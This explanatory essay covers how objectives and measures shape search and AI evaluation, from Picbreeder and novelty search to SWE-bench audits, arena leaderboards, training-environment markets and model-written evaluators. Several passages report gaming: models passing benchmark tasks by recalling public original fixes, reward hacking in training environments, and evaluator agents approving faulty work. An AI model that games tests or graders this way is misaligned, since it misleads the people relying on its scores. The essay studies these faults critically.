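In *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues describe a website that selected pictures by people's taste instead of a formula. A small network generated each picture by converting the coordinates of every point into a shade. Users chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and the site made a new set by randomly changing the networks behind them. Users could publish the results for others to develop further. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that more than 1,000 users produced almost 10,000 pictures in seven years.

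Some pictures resembled cars, butterflies and faces, although the site had no target. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether the same software could find six of these pictures again when each was set as the objective. They replaced the users' choices with a score for similarity to the target, and gave each of 20 runs up to 30,000 generations of 150 pictures.

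| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Picbreeder's users reached the Skull after 74 generations of 15 pictures, or about 1,100 pictures. A full run with the Skull as its objective produced 4.5 million pictures without reaching it. The Skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, so a search for pictures that resembled a skull would have rejected them. Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate similarity score would only make this problem worse.

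The comparison is somewhat biased against searching with a fixed objective, because the researchers chose targets that people had already found. Nobody had asked Picbreeder's users for that skull, and Woolley and Stanley say that even a person would find it virtually impossible to evolve again from scratch. Their results suggest that choosing by taste is a good way to find some appealing picture, but they don't show that it can produce a specific picture that a client has ordered.

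The failure also depended on the search method. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which rewarding variety helped to reach such targets. Another method, which kept the network's structure fixed and adjusted all its parameters towards the target, also worked well.

However, a network that draws the right picture may still be hard to modify. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, the project's web page, shows what happens when someone changes single numbers in networks that draw a skull. Such a change can open the mouth or close an eye in the network that people bred, but it wrecks the skull in the network trained directly on the target. These are selected examples, but they suggest that the way a search reaches a design can affect how easily people can change it later.

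### Asking a model what is interesting

Some researchers use a language model instead of people to decide what is worth exploring. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue that hand-written formulas for novelty fail because of Goodhart's law, since a system can satisfy them with endless trivial variations. They expect a language model to do better because it has learned from people's writing about what interests or bores them.

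One experiment trained agents in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, with 15 "interesting" tasks, 90 "boring" ones and 1,023 impossible ones. The boring tasks were repeats, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one. An agent that practised tasks at random learned three of the interesting tasks. An agent that concentrated on tasks where its success rate was changing learned nine. When GPT-3 also filtered out tasks it classified as boring, the agent learned 14.

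The filter clearly helped, but the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were interesting and had given GPT-3 examples of their choices. The experiment shows that a model can apply a fairly obvious distinction, which is much easier than recognising a promising new design. A later system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has no fixed list of tasks. A model invents each task, compares it with the most similar ones in an archive, and judges whether it is new in an interesting way, so the search depends more on the model's judgement of what is interesting.

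Earle and colleagues tested that taste by rebuilding Picbreeder with Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of the users. The model chose which pictures to breed, publish and develop further across 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated the experiment six times. In one version, they drew the model's personality for each session from a pool of 1,000. In the table, higher scores are better.

| Who chose the pictures | Resemblance to everyday objects | Visual variety | Variety of descriptions |
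|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choices) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

Without the personalities, Gemini found more recognisable objects than random choice did, but hardly any more variety. It often published dozens of nearly identical pictures. With the personalities, it scored close to people, and slightly higher than them on the variety of descriptions.

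That last result is doubtful because Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the descriptions. Between 10% and 20% of the pictures in the many-personality archives were dense, noisy patterns that people could not interpret. Earle and colleagues suspect that these patterns work like adversarial attacks, which exploit a model's weaknesses. If so, the descriptions could vary more than what a person would see in the pictures.

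When the model was given its ten previous steps, it kept returning to the tops of soda cans. In one run, every image on the top-rated list was a can lid with a perfect score of 5. Image generators trained on predicted preference can lose variety in a similar way, but here nobody had set an objective for the pictures.

The results also changed with the judge. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and developed stronger fixations, so a newer model is not necessarily a better judge of what is interesting. Two smaller Qwen models produced almost nothing but noise. Making a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's selections at random increased variety without reducing the number of recognisable objects, so some of the problem seems to come from following the judge too closely.

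### Hard requirements and the final choice

Most engineering has requirements that novelty can't replace. A café page without opening hours is little use, however original its layout. Lehman and Stanley suggest searching for novelty only among candidates that meet certain minimum criteria. A search for café page designs could reject any page that fails to load, leaves out the hours or has unreadable text, much as a program search rejects incorrect programs. This would also keep the search from exploring many useless differences. But some early candidates have to pass, or the search will have nothing to build on.

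Novelty search also doesn't reward refining a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley therefore suggest finding a rough solution with novelty search, then improving it with an ordinary objective. They cite a repeat of the maze experiment in which novelty search alone solved the maze fastest, but combining it with the objective gave more exact solutions.

Mazes are still a standard test for novelty search, and *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) also compares robots by where they finish. Software can easily recognise success in a maze. But a search for posters might produce an excellent one and pass over it, because a novelty score doesn't measure quality.

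Someone therefore has to look through the results. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes a search guided by both human judgement and novelty. With MAP-Elites, a person can judge the results after the search ends. The café owner could look at all six pages and choose the long one with pictures because regular customers like to read about the food, even though it scored 77 and another page scored 88. If the owner lets software pick the page with the highest score instead, the final choice depends on the same proxy as in an ordinary search.

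## Who chooses the measures, and what follows from their choice?

The café owner in the last example could overrule the score and pick another page, but most people affected by a measure cannot, because someone else chose it earlier, often for practical reasons.

| Who chooses | What they choose | What limits them | Who has little say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark authors | Tasks, and the tests that grade them | Which projects have tests, open licences and code that still runs | Projects without tests; people who use the software |
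| AI developers | Which scores to report and which training tasks to buy | What software can score; what rivals report | Their customers |
| Makers of training environments | Simulated tasks and their graders | What a few large buyers want; which experts they can hire | People whom the real work affects |
| Product teams | What counts as success in one product | Staff time; which problems users report | Users who leave without complaining |
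| Platforms | What to record, and which models or designs people see | How quickly and often a response occurs | People who respond later, or not at all |
| Arena voters | The requests and the winners | The two results on offer | Everyone who doesn't visit the site |
| An engineer writing a rubric | Criteria, weights and examples | One person's taste and time | Anyone with different taste |

### Where SWE-bench got its tests

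*SWE-bench* (2023) presents a benchmark of real programming problems, chosen so that software could grade them. The paper starts with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and keeps 2,294 that resolved a reported issue, contributed tests and installed successfully. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes the main check on the tests in the later Verified version, which is that at least one must fail before the original change and pass after it.

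These rules kept about one pull request in 40. They excluded any improvement that developers had made without a test, which probably includes a lot of work on documentation, layout and readability. The projects' developers wrote each test to check one particular change, but SWE-bench uses the same test to judge every other solution to the problem.

OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tasks in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the company published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard score in announcements of new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that many faults remained. The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, finding serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138.

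In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the task did not mention. One task was to make a diagram tool in the project pylint read Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gave the function any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour beyond what the task described. For example, a task from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three. Hiding the tests from agents, as is done here, does not prevent correct solutions from being rejected.

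OpenAI picked problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4% applies only to those problems and not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%. If the other 418 were sound, a model that solved all of them and never guessed a hidden requirement would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which is 2.7 points lower.

Some models didn't need to guess, because the projects and their fixes are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning linked that parameter to the correct release of the web framework Django. OpenAI also got models from OpenAI and two other companies to reproduce original fixes or the text of tasks.

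### The replacement

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks are longer but also come from the history of existing projects. The leading score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these to be broken. A separate group of software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. They found overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading prompts, and tests that covered too little to catch an incomplete fix.

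These figures imply that the leading model passed many broken tasks. A score of 80.3% leaves 144 failures, so even if every failure was on a broken task, the model passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks, or 105 of the 249. Thin tests cannot explain all of these passes, because they were a fault in only about 30 tasks by the agents' count and the main fault in about 69 by the engineers'. In the other cases, the model may have inferred an unstated requirement, been lucky, or found the original answer, which Cursor's auditor reported for many SWE-Bench Pro solutions.

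OpenAI sells coding models that compete on these scores, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people trust. It used its own model's failures to pick the problems for the first audit, and its own agents to investigate in the second. But it had created SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, so both audits contradicted its earlier advice. The first audit also lists individual tasks that anyone can check. An audit by an organisation with no model to sell would be stronger evidence of the exact rates.

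### Which work gets a measure

Other researchers have used similar filters to collect far more tasks. *SWE-rebench* (2025) took tasks from Python projects with permissive licences, using only pull requests that added or changed tests. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) selected projects with a recognisable testing framework, more than 10,000 lines of code and signs of wide use, such as more than 100 stars on GitHub. Small projects and those whose developers test by hand therefore contribute few or no tasks.

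A popular benchmark can also determine which skills developers train. *daVinci-Env* (2026), a collection of training tasks, is limited to Python partly because existing benchmarks mostly cover Python. A model trained on these tasks may improve at Python and score well on Python benchmarks, while its developer learns little about how it handles other languages.

*SWE-rebench V2* (2026) covers 20 languages, with Python at 21.6% of tasks and Go at 20.6%, and includes work on performance, security and user interfaces. It started with 29.5 million pull requests and kept 32,079 tasks, about one in 920. The first large cut removed pull requests without tests, so adding languages broadened the collection but did not bring in untested work. Tests measure behaviour, but maintainers want much else too, since they reject much of the code that passes.

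*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) extends the question to other occupations. It uses a language model to score how feasible it would be to build a training environment for each task in a job. According to the model's instructions, training works best where people can verify the outcome and simulate the work, and subjective tasks count as feasible if someone can divide them into checkable criteria. If this is right, AI will improve fastest at work that is easy to score, which may not be the work where people most want help. The paper's index is built on this assumption, so its scores are not evidence for it.

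### A market for training environments

AI developers now buy many of the measures they train on as part of training environments, which combine a task, the software needed to attempt it and a grader. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI laboratories. Environments for mathematics and coding came first, but demand is growing for ones that cover office work, such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets. The interviewees named reward hacking as a top concern.

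Estimates of spending vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the venture capital firm Wing, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and says it was apparently the largest buyer. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the billion-dollar figure describes a plan and may cover more kinds of work. With so few large buyers, one company's priorities can influence what the sellers build.

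The research firm SemiAnalysis counts more than 35 sellers. Some make copies of websites such as DoorDash, a food delivery service, so that agents can practise using them. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. The buyer and seller can agree on what counts as a successful order without asking the restaurants and couriers who would have to deal with a real one.

Some sellers recruit specialists to write the tasks. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the data company Mercor says it looks for highly skilled software engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers. Their professional standards then shape the grader, but a doctor's idea of a good consultation may differ from a patient's.

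Expertise can also influence which subjects get environments. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained using 147 environments, most of them built by the team that trained it. The team's own environments concentrated on finance, scientific research and machine learning, where it had experience. The team also used open-source environments and found problems with nearly all of them, including reward hacking, incomplete specifications and missing solutions. Outsiders can find such faults in open environments, but not in those a laboratory has bought for private use.

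### Choosing which score to publish

Voters in a public arena pick winners from the models the platform shows them, and the platform also decides which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, an older ranking of chatbots from the company behind Code Arena. Using data on 2 million votes, it found that some companies tested many unreleased models and published a score only for the version they chose. Meta had 27 such models on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none.

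To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper's simulation results are inconsistent. In one place, testing ten versions adds about 100 points, and in another, testing 20 adds about 50.

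LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the simulated gains depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The response also says that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, and that any company may test several versions if the site has capacity.

A rough calculation supports the smaller figure for chance alone. With 3,000 votes and a win rate near 50%, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest rating among 50 identical models would average about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, above the true rating. That could still move a model up the ranking, since four models ranked between the identical copies, whose ratings were 17 points apart. The advantage shrinks as people vote on the released model.

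Real differences between versions do not disappear in this way. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out the arena's objections, argues that a benchmark should help a company select its best model. That is reasonable if the arena's voters want the same things as the model's users. However, Willison (2025) records that in April 2025 the platform said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference. The platform then added the version Meta had released publicly.

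Willison was also disappointed by the platform's first response to the paper. He argued that companies have an incentive to game the ranking if they can submit dozens of models and leave the lower scores unpublished. LMArena later planned to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in if the company had tested more than ten versions at once. This would reduce the effect of chance, but it would not meet Singh and colleagues' request to reveal the scores of versions that a company rejected. LMArena's policy, updated in September, still limits the leaderboard to generally available models (LMArena, 2025).

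A company whose models appear more often also gets more data about what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for visitors. When the researchers raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. As LMArena points out, an AI model judges ArenaHard, so this result doesn't show how many more human votes the trained model would win.

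Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Eight of the paper's 13 authors were at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and the platform sells evaluations to companies whose models it ranks.

Fairer rules would not change who votes on these leaderboards. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that the leaderboards measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users with typical questions, rather than how well a model handles long and consequential tasks. The argument rests largely on Singh and colleagues' findings, and the paper does not test it. Still, a company choosing a model for months of work on its own software should be cautious about relying on votes cast during brief visits.

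### Letting product teams and experts decide

Product teams can define success for their own users instead of adopting a public benchmark. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of Descript, whose agent edits videos. Descript tests whether the agent avoids breaking anything, does what the user asked, and does it well. The product team wrote the criteria, a model applies them, and people periodically check the model's grades.

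Anthropic recommends letting product managers, salespeople and staff who help customers contribute tests, because they know what users need. It also warns against testing a behaviour only in cases where it should occur. If a team checks only that an assistant searches the web when it should, the assistant may learn to search for almost everything. Anthropic therefore added questions to its tests that Claude should answer without searching.

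Correcting a measure can greatly change a score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark whose grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…. After researchers fixed such faults and gave the agent a less restrictive set-up, it scored 95%. Because the model had not changed, the increase is evidence about the grading and the set-up. Anthropic gives no comparable evidence that Descript's users got better videos after the team wrote its criteria.

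Product teams also have practical limits, so they tend to choose measures they can record quickly and often, such as the clicks Meta used to train its advertising model.

*LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, March 2026) compared two rubrics for grading web pages that coding agents had built from designs in Figma, a design program. A language model wrote one rubric, with eight criteria, and experienced front-end engineers wrote the other, with four. Three model judges graded the same 92 attempts with each rubric. The average agreement between judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.46 with the language model's rubric and 0.60 with the engineers' rubric.

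The engineers defined their criteria through events a judge could see in the record, such as whether the agent saved the design's colours and spacing before building components. Such events are easier to agree on than a general idea of good planning. Some of the improvement may also come from having half as many criteria.

Judges who agree with one another can still be wrong. On individual attempts, the models agreed with a human expert little more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.06 for the process and 0.08 for the finished page. Gemini CLI got the highest grade for checking its builds, but the expert preferred its pages in only 31% of comparisons. The expert rubric made the grades more consistent, but these results don't show that it made them better at predicting which page people would choose.

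Gupta and Chandwani also compared agents with and without the engineers' written guidance in seven pairs of runs. The guidance raised the average process grade by 0.33 on a five-point scale, but it described the same steps that the judges graded, so the higher grade partly shows that the agents followed their instructions. The effect on finished work is more persuasive. Only two of the seven runs without guidance produced a page ready to put online, compared with 78 of 96 in the main experiment, where all agents had the guidance. This small test used only three design tasks, so the real difference could be much smaller.

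### Agents that agree on what "done" means

An AI system can also write its own criteria. The Anthropic engineer who wrote the web design rubric later built a system that plans and writes whole applications. One agent expanded a request of a few sentences into a full specification. Before each stage of work, a second agent proposed what it would build and how to check it, and a third reviewed the proposal. The two agents revised this "sprint contract" until they agreed, and the second agent then wrote the code. When the system built a program for making video games, the contract for one stage had 27 criteria for the level editor alone.

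The engineer could play a game in the finished program but not in a version made by a single agent. The finished program also cost more than 20 times as much. This was one comparison, and the larger system also had a planner and a separate evaluator, so it's unclear how much the contracts contributed. Some problems also remained despite the contracts, such as a wall too high to jump, which the engineer got stuck behind.

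A contract between agents can only be as good as their understanding of the request. The request for the game maker listed a level editor, a sprite editor, behaviours for the game's characters and a test mode. The planner added sound, animation and a tool for generating artwork with AI, partly because the engineer had told it to look for places to add AI features. The agents could then meet every criterion for a feature that was not in the request.

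The engineer had to correct the evaluator too. Early versions found real faults but rated them unimportant and approved the work. Several times, the engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgements that differed from their own and rewrote its instructions. The evaluator therefore still depended on one person's standards, even though agents wrote the individual criteria.

### Evaluators written by a model

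*Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program search that writes some of its own evaluators for problems where a proper test takes too long to run on every candidate. For example, repeatedly charging a physical battery to measure its lifespan can take four days, and a detailed simulation of a large network can take 11 to 27 hours.

A fixed proxy can save time but may fail when the search reaches cases unlike those the proxy was built on, a problem known as extremal Goodhart. One search for brighter versions of a fluorescent protein used a model trained on versions close to the natural one. As the search moved further from the natural protein, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

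Janus keeps revising its proxies as the search proceeds:

1. A language model writes short programs that predict how well a candidate will do, using what it knows about the subject.
2. The system fits the numbers in these programs to real test results. It favours programs that rank the best known candidates near the top.
3. Several of these evaluators together score new candidates and help decide which ones deserve a real test.
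4. Only candidates that pass the real test can become parents of later ones. The result also changes how much the system trusts each evaluator that recommended them.

An evaluator's weight depends on (1 − a)F + ag, where F is its score on stored results and g measures how well its recent recommendations turned out. Here a is n/(n + κ), where n is the number of those recommendations with real results and κ is a constant. If κ is 5, a is 0.5 after five results and 0.9 after 45. An evaluator that starts recommending poor candidates therefore loses influence. The system keeps separate weights for different kinds of candidate because an evaluator may be reliable for only some of them.

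Janus also sends some candidates for a real test without ranking them. Otherwise, if all the evaluators underrated one kind of design, the mistake might go unnoticed.

The table shows how many real tests each method needed to reach 99% of the improvement an ordinary program search had made by the end of its run.

| Task | Ordinary search | Janus | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging a battery quickly | 82 | 32 | 61% |
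| Managing queues in a network | 222 | 100 | 55% |
| Separating light by wavelength | 48 | 40 | 17% |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 | 80% |
| Delivering perishable goods | 29 | 5 | 83% |

The average reduction is 59.1%. Each method had only three runs per task, so the individual figures are uncertain. One alternative proxy, a standard statistical model that compared candidates by the similarity of their code, did worse than ordinary search without a proxy on four of the five tasks.

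The evaluators that Janus evolved also ranked new candidates better than its initial ones did. On the battery task, the researchers tested both evaluators on 40 later candidates that they had not used to fit either one. The score for ranking the top three correctly rose from 0.69 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. The evolved evaluator had added factors such as peak temperature, which the real test also took into account.

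In these experiments, however, the "real" tests were computer simulations. A charging program that exploited an error in the battery simulator would still have passed. Liu and colleagues show that a model can write useful proxies for a test people have chosen, but people still have to decide whether that test represents what they want. For the battery, they would need to charge physical cells with the winning program and check for damage the simulator might miss.

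Agents' contracts need a similar check from outside. The person who asked for the game maker could read the proposed criteria before the agents start and remove unwanted features. That person could also try the result without looking at its score and turn each problem they find into a new criterion. This takes time, but without it an agent's misunderstanding of the request can affect both the program and the test used to approve it.
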